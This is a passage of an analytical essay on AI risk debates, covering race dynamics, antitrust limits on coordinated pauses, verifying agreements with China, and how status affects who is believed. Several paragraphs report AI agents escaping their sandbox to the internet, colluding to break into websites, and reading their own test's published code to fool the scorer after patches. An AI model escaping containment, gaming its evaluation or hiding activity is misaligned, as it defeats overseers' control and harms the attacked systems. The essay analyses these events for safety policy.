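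But Anthropic had called for an internationally coordinated way to pause on 4 June, nearly seven weeks before the 21 July disclosure, and in April it had alarmed the US government with news of an earlier Mythos model's hacking skills. The lines ABC11 quoted from the letter are about AI research speeding up and don't mention a break-in. OpenAI helped to shape the letter's wording, and that work may well have started before the disclosure. The incident probably brought more signatures and urgency to an effort already under way, but nobody can say how many people would have signed without it.

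The same problem affects the company heads' statements in September. Reuters linked them to reports of agents colluding to break into websites, but also to public warnings from Anthropic researchers and a growing belief that recursive self-improvement was near. In its assessment, Anthropic gives the difficulty of predicting such behaviour as one reason for supporting pacing. A company that in June already wanted a way to pause would naturally cite later incidents, whether or not they had influenced it.

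There is little evidence on whether these scenarios change individual minds. Cotra wrote that the July attack felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. She had studied these risks for years, so her reaction is weak evidence of how sceptics responded. Field found that a short text on AI safety had no clear effect on researchers' opinions, and a similar experiment could use an incident report instead. It should also ask participants a year later whether they had changed anything in their work, because agreeing with a report takes no effort.

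### Drawbacks of scenarios

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only an 11% chance of coming true in full. Lifland put the chance that AI systems would have the particular goals described in "AI 2027" at perhaps 10% or 20%.

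But Lifland also pointed out that a story can be too normal. An extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month has about a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years, yet an author who always writes down the most likely event for each month will never include it. Authors can help by saying which parts of a story they would bet on. A good precaution can also work even if parts of the story are wrong. Properly cutting off the July agents' internet access would have stopped them from reaching Hugging Face, whatever their goal was there.

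Scenarios may also advertise the technology. In "AI 2027", the fictional company OpenBrain gains an enormous lead by automating its research, and an ambitious executive could treat that as a plan to follow. "AI 2027" is explicitly a prediction and not a recommendation, but readers can ignore that. The advertising may have mattered little in 2025, when OpenAI was already openly aiming for superintelligence.

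The risk of giving ideas to attackers is easier to manage, because the one-page form needs no working method. Defenders learn which service to check without attackers learning much. But AI systems can also read what is published. After the July agents reached the internet, some found the published paper and code for their own test and used them to plan how to fool the scoring program. Developers therefore have some reason to keep test details private, even though this makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

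A more serious problem is that companies may fix each failure without addressing its cause. OpenAI's engineers closed the gaps they knew about in early July, and the agents found new ones within days. Some patching is unavoidable, and researchers can learn from each patch. If the same behaviour returns by a different route, they know that the tendency remains and that they need to change the training. Cotra worried that the July events might be the last clear warning, because later agents could hide their activity better. If she is right, developers who respond only to incidents they can see will eventually miss an important one.

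Finally, a forecast that misses can damage its authors' credibility. Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland said the title drew more attention to the date than the authors had expected, and in November 2025 they added a note explaining it. If 2027 passes without superhuman AI, many people will remember the title but not the note. Christiano's undated essay doesn't carry this risk, but it can't gain credibility from a correct date either. Teams that write a page about next week's test have much less to lose, because if the agents behave well, the team has only spent an afternoon on the page.

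## Does caution only hand the lead to a less careful competitor?

Suppose a team writes a good failure scenario, sees the warning sign and stops its training run. Its competitors may carry on. Developers who are already careful are the most likely to heed a warning. If calls for caution work only on them, developers who ignored the warning will build the most capable systems, and caution will have made a catastrophe more likely. People who agree that strong AI is dangerous can still raise this objection, and the more dangerous they think it is, the more they should care who builds it first.

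Scott Alexander's "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" (2022) sets out a version of the argument that caution hands the lead to less careful developers. Grace's "Let's think about slowing down AI" (2022) summarises it roughly as follows. Campaigners would mostly slow down American companies, and criticism of people who advance AI would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful of them. Whoever carried on would determine how safe the first very powerful system was and whose values it served. This argument implies that restraint would do harm, not just that it would be useless because someone else would do the work anyway.

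The harm done by restraint depends on how much safer the careful developer's system would have been than a competitor's. Grace, who also led the AI Impacts surveys, pointed out that it helps little for a careful developer to win if nobody knows how to make strong AI safe. The harm also depends on whether competitors keep up their speed when the leader slows, which is doubtful if they have been copying the leader.

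*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this objection as a formula. In this formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure, and every country cuts safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a disaster that destroys both countries, so racing will always look sensible in the model.

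### Grace's game

In Grace's game, which includes the risk of disaster, two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds gives up 1 unit. If only one player builds, it takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a chance *p* that everyone loses 10 units and nobody takes anything. Grace set *p* at 50%, but varying it shows where the incentives change.

- Building alone pays 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −10 with probability *p*, minus the cost of 1. That comes to 9 − 20*p*.
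- If both build, neither takes anything from the other, and each gets −1 − 10*p*.
- A player who abstains while the other builds gets −10, losing 10 units either to the rival or to the disaster.
- If neither builds, both get 0.

If the rival abstains, building is better when *p* is below 0.45, because 9 − 20*p* is then more than 0. If the rival builds, building is better when *p* is below 0.9, because −1 − 10*p* is then more than −10.

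When *p* is below 0.45, then, building is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At *p* = 0.1, for example, both players build and each expects to lose 2, although neither would lose anything if both abstained. A player who stops while the other builds loses 10, so the race objection is correct here about anyone acting alone.

When *p* is between 0.45 and 0.9, each player does best to match the other. Both building and both abstaining are stable outcomes, but both players prefer the outcome where both abstain. At *p* = 0.5, the payoffs are as follows.

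| Payoff to A, then to B | B builds | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| A abstains | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Above 0.9, abstaining is better even if the rival builds, because disaster is so likely that the small chance of avoiding defeat doesn't justify building.

Trust matters most when *p* is in the middle range. At *p* = 0.5, a player should abstain only if it is at least 80% sure that the rival will too. At *p* = 0.7, being about 29% sure is enough. Below 0.45, a player does better by building even if the rival is certain to abstain, so reassurance doesn't help and an agreement would need penalties.

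Grace's made-up payoffs count extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. With those payoffs, the typical surveyed researcher's 5% risk estimate favours racing, because it is far below the lower threshold of 0.45. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, that threshold falls to about 0.08. At a 5% risk, a player who considers extinction more than 17 times as bad as losing should match the rival instead of always building.

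The upper threshold stays at 0.9 however bad extinction is, because in the game a second builder adds no risk. This is probably the game's least realistic assumption, since two hurried projects have more chances to go wrong than one. If one builder creates a 10% risk of extinction and extinction counts as a loss of 100, abstaining is better even against a rival who is certain to build, as long as a second builder would add more than 8 percentage points to the risk.

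### What the game leaves out

In practice, players disagree about *p*. If one company thinks the risk is 60% and its rival thinks it is 10%, the rival will build regardless. The worried company then does better to build too, because it expects to lose 7 if it builds and 10 if it doesn't. Both end up building something that one of them thinks will probably kill everyone. Evidence that convinces the less worried company would help much more than restraint by the worried one.

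The game also has only two players. At *p* = 0.5, a player needed to be 80% sure that its rival would hold back. A company with five rivals, each independently 95% likely to hold back, can be only 77% sure that all of them will. Repeated play helps, since players can punish cheating in the next round, but that threat won't deter cheating if one round of it could win permanent control or end the human race.

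Real players also differ in strength. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a lagging one that choose between pausing and racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe attached to racing. Three of its four possible worlds resemble the ranges in Grace's game. In the fourth, as the race objection predicts, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. This happens only if the laggard isn't very afraid of catastrophe. In the model, a race is most likely when the two states are nearly level. Two of the paper's authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which wants a moratorium, though the model still allows races under many conditions.

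### Slowing down against a rival who is racing

Grace also built a more detailed model, in which each player divides its effort between safety and capability. More capability work raises a player's chance of finishing first. Safety work makes the player's own system safer and, to a lesser extent, the rival's.

One of her examples seems like a clear case for racing. The rival puts all its effort into capability. A player who puts all their effort into safety goes from a 50% chance of winning to zero, and only half of their safety work carries over to the rival. Unsafe AI has a 14% chance of ending badly, split equally between doom and a mediocre future that nobody can undo. The rival also has a 5% chance of spoiling the outcome even if its AI is safe.

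The careful player should still put everything into safety. If the best outcome is worth 100 and all the bad ones roughly zero, the expected result when both race is about 84. If the careful player works only on safety and loses for certain, the chance that the rival's AI ends badly falls from 14% to 7%, and the expected result rises to about 88.

The result depends heavily on what share of safety work carries over to a rival. With these numbers, racing becomes the better choice if that share falls below about a sixth. A company can publish a method for detecting deception, but it can't make a rival use it. Grace thought her models were probably not very good, and claimed only that the right speed is much less obvious than people assume.

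### Why companies say they cannot slow alone

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter blamed competitive pressure, which is plausible given how closely matched the leading companies are. A company with a two-month lead would lose first place by pausing for four. In its June essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic warned that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

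OpenAI paused twice on its own in 2026 and still had a new top model by mid-November. So a company can stop for a few weeks without falling far behind, and the claim that nobody can slow down alone applies to longer delays. The claim is also convenient for companies, because one that promises to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until there is an agreement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can do more good by staying near the front, because competitors copy its practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field. The mechanism is believable for practices that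 would hurt a company less than losing good engineers, but much less so for a year's delay, which might itself drive engineers away.

### The antitrust problem

If companies cannot slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together, but that may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some agreements as illegal without considering any justification. Deals between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead (2026) explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks very much like such a deal.

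The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. A company that decides to pause for its own reasons, even under public pressure, faces little risk. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and orders pauses, the arrangement is still risky but easier to defend than a formal agreement among the companies, which is the riskiest option. Felstead's main point is that the commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove in court that the companies had made an agreement.

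A safety argument might not protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard an association of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic if the danger were a catastrophe for people who never bought anything from the companies, but a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and triple damages if the court disagrees.

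On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that a coordinated slowdown reduces the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. Their lead lawyer argued that leaving safety to private agreements between profit-making companies is itself dangerous, and that argument has force even for someone who wants AI to slow down.

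Amodei had asked the US government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. The reception was hostile. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability, which the administration called "moat-digging", meaning building defences against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". Some suspicion is reasonable, because a shared limit on the pace of AI development protects whoever is already ahead.

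A law would avoid most of the problem. If Congress required developers to stop at specified levels of capability, companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead thought this was the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* also leaves decisions about pace to democratic governments, and in November Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

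So far the government has preferred promises from AI companies to binding rules. In late September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

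### China

An American law would still leave Chinese developers free to continue. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules that govern it. It also argued that democracies held a substantial lead in computing power. Amodei called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach strong AI first. He still wants to slow down, so he thinks competition with China limits how much to slow but doesn't rule it out.

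How much the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends on how quickly China would catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, worked through an example in which the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, the follower has fewer ideas left to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader therefore has more time than its lead suggests. But some of the domestic speed limits that Gan tested raised the risk to the world even though they made the leader's own AI safer, because the follower caught up when both had very powerful systems. These numbers come from a scenario, not from measurements of China.

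Many precautions would slow a developer far less than a pause would. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises a later essay in which Alexander argued that safety rules would not make the US lose the race. He estimated that the US had about ten times China's computing power and that safety rules would add no more than 1–2% to the cost of training. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, losing 2% of it sets a developer back about five days. Alexander also thought that controls on chip exports mattered far more than safety rules. This is a good answer to people who oppose testing and reporting because of China, but it doesn't justify a halt of several years.

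The other reply is that China has reasons to slow down too. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief, common among American policymakers, that whoever reaches AGI first wins. A government doesn't win by getting there first if it loses control of its own AI. Grace added that if fear of China is the only thing stopping the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

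Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. Freezing both sides where they are favors whichever is ahead. This is awkward for Amodei, who wants cooperation with China while keeping the export controls that help to hold it back. Smaller steps are easier. The White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the think tank IFP recommended using the two governments' talks to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

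### What verification would need

*Verifying* restraint means checking that the other side has slowed down. To check this at a company, outsiders need to see its training runs as well as its finished models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has started giving evaluators this access. Such evaluators could have told the public exactly when OpenAI's second pause began.

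Inspectors checking an agreement between countries would probably start with chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on the computing power used in training, because AI safety science is too immature for governments to judge each system directly. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train models only in audited data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide, but better algorithms are much easier to hide and let a country do more with the same chips.

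Inspectors would face other problems too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that developers can train models covertly and copy the results, and that no global authority can punish them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines how inspectors might find hidden backdoors in chips, account for all the computing work a data centre does, and protect whistleblowers from their own governments. Using several methods at once makes sense because a country that can fool one may not fool the rest.

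Verification also gets harder the longer a pause lasts. In Gan's example, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, but if it resumes after two years, it needs less than six. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the limit would be about 32 months. If it cost twice as much, no agreement would work even at the start.

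Plan A's pause would last five years, so on these figures it would need much cheaper monitoring or other help. For example, if both countries verifiably carry out matching safety research, Gan's original limit rises from 19 months to about 25. Restricting new data centres should also help, because growth in computing power shortens the time to respond. The exact number of months depends on payoffs that Gan assumed.

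Even perfect monitoring might not prevent a last-minute race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a country that can see its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose everything. The proposed remedy is to share the gains from winning. In Grace's game, building is the best choice whatever the rival does as long as the risk is below 45%. If a sole builder takes only 4 units from the other player instead of 10, that threshold falls to about 21%, and the risk above which nobody should build falls from 90% to 75%.

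## How does status affect who speaks and who is believed?

In Grace's game, evidence that convinces the less worried player does more good than restraint by the worried one. But when people judge evidence, they usually notice who presents it. A researcher may keep a worry private for fear of looking foolish, and an outsider may describe a real danger to people who have already decided not to listen. Both would be effects of status, meaning how other people regard a person or field. Everyone relies on status to some extent when choosing what to read, so pointing this out insults neither side. Researchers can test for these effects as they would test other claims about behaviour.

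### Why insiders stay quiet

In a 2022 Twitter discussion about why people who know the arguments about AI risk still try to build AGI, one participant thought nobody had yet made the case clearly enough. Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, doubted clearer arguments would change much, because it is very hard to convince people that their job does more harm than good. He quoted the old remark that a man struggles to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it.

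Rob Bensinger of MIRI disagreed with both of them. He pointed to a huge number of introductions for every kind of reader, and thought that researchers could talk about AGI far more than they did without coming close to resigning. Many of them could also get other good jobs. He thought the main problem was that worry spread slowly through the field, because researchers who became worried rarely told colleagues. He gave three reasons for this.

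One reason researchers hesitate to speak about AI risk is that the subject sounds odd, and they don't want to look like cranks from outside the field. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, took the possibility of superhuman AI very seriously from 2006. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes his website, where he introduced the subject by saying he risked "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles".

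Bensinger also thought that colleagues may hear the worry as an attack on the field and an attempt to lower its status. AI researchers had some reason to be sensitive about this. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, wrote in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". Broken promises had in fact led to deep cuts in funding. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote that as a result most researchers had by 2012 stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and had narrowed their ambitions to tasks such as autonomous driving.

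Most scientists are unfamiliar with the idea of giving up research because of its long-term effects on society. Someone who drops a promising project because it might bring AGI closer may feel alone, since they can't cite a rule that the whole field respects, as a researcher who reports an error in their own paper can.

Bensinger also said that researchers want their work to sound important, but that anyone who says concretely what success would mean sounds like a science fiction writer. He thought researchers had found many ways around this, such as objecting that "AGI" is the wrong word, promising to cure cancer without mentioning what else would change, or putting all the large effects off until "someday". Some researchers called the whole subject irresponsible speculation, including, he complained, arguments that AGI was more than a century away.

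Some of this vagueness was probably honest, because nobody knew when AGI would arrive. But a researcher can admit ignorance without changing the subject. For example, the AI pioneer John McCarthy used to say that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years.

### Embarrassment or self-interest?

Bensinger's and Habryka's explanations lead to different predictions.

| | If researchers fear sounding odd | If researchers resist hearing that their job does harm |
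|---|---|---|
| Anonymous surveys | Much more worry than in public | Little more worry than in public |
| Guesses about colleagues | Colleagues seem less worried than they are | Guesses are about right |
| Who worries least in private | Little connection with the job | People whose own work the argument condemns |
| After a respected colleague speaks out | Many others soon follow | Few follow, unless speaking costs them nothing |

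The anonymous surveys fit Bensinger's explanation fairly well, since over half of the researchers in the largest one gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. By 2015, senior people who had never shown concern in public were also telling Russell privately that the field needed to take the issue very seriously. Neither piece of evidence is decisive, because nobody has compared what the same people say in public and in private.

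Researchers' guesses about their colleagues' views fit Bensinger's explanation less well. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) also asked the language researchers they surveyed for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* to predict how many others would agree with each statement. Respondents could be badly wrong. On average they guessed that 47% of their colleagues thought bigger versions of existing systems could solve practically any important problem in the field, when only 17% did. But 58% agreed that understanding AGI should be a significant priority, and respondents predicted a similar split. So language researchers who cared about AGI in 2022 did not generally think they were alone.

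Researchers may still have had good reason to keep quiet. If 42% of the field disagrees with you and three colleagues chosen at random review your paper, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of them disagrees. Even a researcher who knows exactly how opinion is divided can decide that the subject isn't worth the trouble.

The same survey gives some support to Habryka's explanation. In it, 82% of academics said private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. People may well find it harder to criticise whoever pays them. But people who dislike corporate influence are also less likely to take a corporate job, and the survey can't separate these two effects. A better test would be to survey the same researchers anonymously about AI risk before and after they changed jobs. If Habryka is right, people who leave a frontier company should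 become more worried in private, as well as more willing to say so.

Some practitioners may also stay quiet because they have no opinion to share. An employee of a large technology company, replying to Bensinger, said that machine learning staff were so busy with everyday technical problems that they had neither the capacity nor the incentive to form views about the distant future. Such people would stay quiet in an anonymous survey too, or answer it without much thought.

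Sociologists have long argued over similar explanations. Some hold that a profession's public statements smooth over conflicting demands on its members, and others that they serve its members' interests. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, thought that scientists' statements did both. His best example is a 1982 report by a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, which opposed government controls on publishing research that might help the Soviet military. The panel described university science as basic knowledge, well removed from weapons, when it argued against the controls, and as essential to American technology when it argued for more funding. Gieryn did not accuse the panel of bad faith, because both descriptions were true. Conflicting demands had produced the two descriptions, and scientists' interests guided which one they used.

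The best way to combine Bensinger's and Habryka's points is probably to say that AI researchers can sincerely believe both that their work will transform the world and that talk of superintelligence is premature. Habryka's point helps explain which belief comes to mind when someone asks whether the work is dangerous.

### Grand claims from people with little standing

Outsiders can speak freely, but people may not believe them. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a LessWrong post by a graduate student in pure mathematics, argued that the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was making this problem worse. It complained about statements such as one in which Yudkowsky said which colleague would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety" if a meteorite hit him.

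The student argued that listeners who find a claim unbelievable think less of the speaker, and then of whatever else the speaker supports. Someone who hears an implausible boast from a campaigner against existential risk therefore becomes less willing to think about existential risk. This happens even if the boast is true, because the audience cannot check it. The reaction is especially strong when the claim looks like a bid for status. Other people then avoid the subject too, so that nobody associates them with the boast. The student concluded that donations to the institute were probably doing harm, and urged donors to withhold money until its staff took more care.

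The student reported that Michael Vassar of the institute said anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be much use on the problem anyway, but allowed that this might be a misunderstanding and invited Vassar to correct it. If that was Vassar's answer, it was a poor one. People with no time to study a question have to rely on rough signs of who is worth hearing, and it is reasonable to count a stranger's claim to be nearly irreplaceable against them. One commenter, who already took the risks seriously and called themselves exceptionally easy to win over, still kept seeing things on the forum that looked like signs of a crank.

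Carl Shulman, who also took part in the debate, accepted that the institute had put some people off but thought its overall effect was good. The student's evidence came mainly from acquaintances at graduate school, and in 2014 the student added a note that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute. Later events favour Shulman. In December 2025 Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that many of the most prominent AI safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing with helping to bring them into the field. But people who read the same writing and decided to stay away are much harder to find, and nobody has counted them.

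Bensinger's advice in 2022 was almost the opposite of the student's. He wanted people to say what they thought far more bluntly, because candour makes an unusual subject normal. In support, he quoted a passage comparing Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Hawking wrote a careful essay about AI in 2014, and little changed. Then Musk said that building AGI was like "summoning the demon", and journalists waited for a public backlash that never came.

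The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. Musk already had a reputation as a successful engineer and businessman when he made the remark, so listeners had reason to wonder whether he might be right. An unknown person who says the same thing mostly confirms listeners' suspicions about people who say such things. The student was also objecting to claims about the speaker's own importance, and a person can be very blunt about AI without making any. Even Musk's remark drew criticism from an article in Slate, which complained that talk of demons might hinder the sober cooperation Musk himself wanted.

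### Who counts as an expert?

Scott Alexander thought that skeptics of AI risk kept raising their standard for who counted as a respectable supporter. When he became interested in the subject around 2007, people told him to come back when someone besides cranks on the internet believed in it. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk expressed concern, people replied that no real experts were concerned. Popular Science wrote in 2015 that "genuine A.I. researchers", who struggle to make systems work at all, weren't worried.

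Alexander compiled his list of researchers in reply to that claim. He included only full professors with widely cited work and respected scientists in industry, all of whom had made several strong statements about superintelligence. The list included Russell, Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. It disproves the claim that no real expert was concerned, but it can't show how common the concern was, because Alexander chose people who held it. The people on the list also wanted different things. Hans Moravec, for instance, expected robots to replace humanity and welcomed this.

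A reader objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, much as people who hope to find life on Mars may become astrophysicists. Alexander replied that anyone who calls insiders biased and outsiders ignorant has ruled out trusting anyone. Another reader answered that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is logically correct, but someone who believes it has to examine the arguments directly and can't keep treating the sceptics among the same insiders as reliable.

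Gieryn calls this sort of dispute boundary work. Scientists describe science in whatever way best separates it from a rival, and so decide who may speak for it. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh the rivals were the phrenologists, who claimed to read a person's character from the shape of the skull. William Hamilton, a critic, challenged their leader, George Combe, to "produce a single practical anatomist" who would stake his reputation on the theory. Combe replied that the anatomists had already shown their contempt and could not judge fairly, and he invited the public to check the evidence for themselves. The anatomists won. Combe failed to get a chair at the university, the phrenologists could not form a section of the British Association, and physiologists later used some phrenological ideas without accepting phrenologists as scientists.

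Hamilton's challenge closely resembles the demand for genuine AI researchers, and Combe's answer resembles some replies from people worried about AI. But phrenology was false, and keeping it out of the university did science no harm. The fact that a field excludes outsiders therefore doesn't show whether they are right. Alexander could name leading practitioners when he met this challenge, which is a more useful difference between the two cases.

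In AI, people who build systems are often treated as more credible than people who don't. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) discusses the common argument that many leading safety researchers write no code and so are not qualified to judge the risk. It responds that nobody needs to work in a laboratory to understand the danger of a pandemic from a biological weapon. This is right about consequences, since somebody who has never trained a network can see why a system that resists correction would be dangerous. But experience of training models helps a good deal with the technical question of whether a particular kind of training is likely to produce such a system.

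Gieryn noticed that boundary work can also protect a profession from blame by attributing harm to outsiders who misuse its knowledge. Machine learning researchers do this when they say that scientists only publish methods and that companies or governments decide how to use them. The excuse is weaker when the researcher works for one of those companies.

### Eight introductions to AI safety

Some evidence about who gets a hearing comes from machine learning researchers themselves. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Vael Gates and Collin Burns (2022) asked roughly 28 randomly selected authors from three leading machine learning conferences to read or watch eight short introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table shows the introductions' approximate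 rank on each scale, with a range for ties.

| Author | Author's work in 2022 | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Machine learning professor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates | Social scientist who interviewed AI researchers | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman | Professor of language processing | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| John Schulman | Co-founder of OpenAI | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
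| Stuart Russell | AI professor | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Paul Christiano | Safety researcher, formerly at OpenAI | 6–7 | Not given | 4–7 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Analyst at a grant-making organisation | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joe Carlsmith | Philosopher at the same organisation | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Readings by machine learning researchers for other machine learning researchers did best, and the philosopher's talk did worst. Gates and Burns remarked that people who already worried about AI thought very highly of Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, so those people's favourite introductions may be poor choices for machine learning researchers. In written comments, researchers asked for empirical evidence and to hear from AI researchers, and they disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk.

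The study can't show that researchers listen to people like themselves, because the readings also differed in subject and style. Steinhardt's posts mainly argue that AI systems change in surprising ways as they grow, and say little about human extinction, while Carlsmith's talk is about extinction throughout. One reader of the results suspected that researchers prefer arguments about AI safety that leave out the alarming part. Technical authors also wrote the technical readings, so a preference for technical writing would produce much the same ranking as a preference for technical people.

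Everyone saw the authors' names, and everyone received the readings in the same suggested order, with Russell and Bowman first and Schulman last. Someone who reads Carlsmith's argument after half an hour of reading Steinhardt may react differently from someone who reads it first. The average scores for liking Steinhardt and Gates were 5.7 and 5.4, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most importantly, the researchers rated how much they liked and agreed with each reading, but nobody asked how far it had changed their minds. A reader can agree entirely with a mild article without thinking or acting any differently afterward.

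Two results count against a simple effect of status. Gates, who was not an AI researcher, came second, while Christiano, who had helped develop training on human preferences, came in the lower half. But Gates's talk reported what machine learning researchers thought, so it may have benefited from their status.

### The same text under different names

Giving researchers the same text under different authors' names would settle the matter. A reader suggested this to Gates soon after the results came out, but Gates replied that they probably lacked the time, money and access to researchers.

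*Pandora's Box* describes an experiment in which economists in Innsbruck asked 3,300 researchers to review a paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, his former student, who had only 42 citations. Some invitations named only Smith, some only Inoua, and some neither. Of the researchers who saw Smith's name, 38.5% agreed to review the paper, compared with 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's and 30.7% of those who saw no name. The reviews differed much more. The team reported that 23% of reviewers recommended rejection when they saw Smith's name, 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw Inoua's.

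In machine learning, an author's name seems to have a real but much smaller effect. ICLR, a leading conference in the field, began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) compared 5,027 submissions from before and after the change and found that scores for the most prestigious authors fell. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 18,000 submissions to the 2026 conference, including some already posted online, where reviewers could find out who wrote them. Ratings rose with the standing of the authors' institutions whether or not a paper was already online, but they rose more steeply when it was. The extra rise between the lowest- and highest-ranked institutions was at most about 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

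That is a small amount, and authors who post early may differ from others in ways the study missed. The effect was largest for papers near the borderline between acceptance and rejection, where a small difference can change the outcome. Results from other fields are mixed. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* states its result in its title, and *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* explains that controlled experiments are rare because journals can't easily experiment on papers that affect people's careers.

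Economists were about a third more likely to agree to review the paper under Smith's name than under Inoua's. That difference may be a better guide here than the reviews themselves, because reviewers have to read the paper, while a busy researcher can ignore an essay on AI risk. If status has a similar effect on who reads about AI risk, an unknown author loses a fair number of readers before they see any of the arguments.

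A version of this experiment for AI safety would be fairly easy to run. A well-known machine learning researcher and a philosopher could write an essay together, so that experimenters could show each reader the researcher's name, the philosopher's name or no name without inventing a false author. Given the spread of scores in the Gates and Burns study, detecting a half-point difference on the 7-point scale would take about 75 readers for each version, or 225 in all. If one person in ten replied, as in Field's survey, the experimenters would need to write to about 2,250 people. They should ask readers how likely they think a catastrophe is, both before and after reading the essay. A second essay, on a less alarming subject, would show whether the name matters more when the claim sounds strange.

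### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates asked when they expected AGI and what they thought of two arguments. The first was that a highly intelligent system would fail to do exactly what its designers intended, and the second was that such a system would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. The researchers were fairly evenly split on both.

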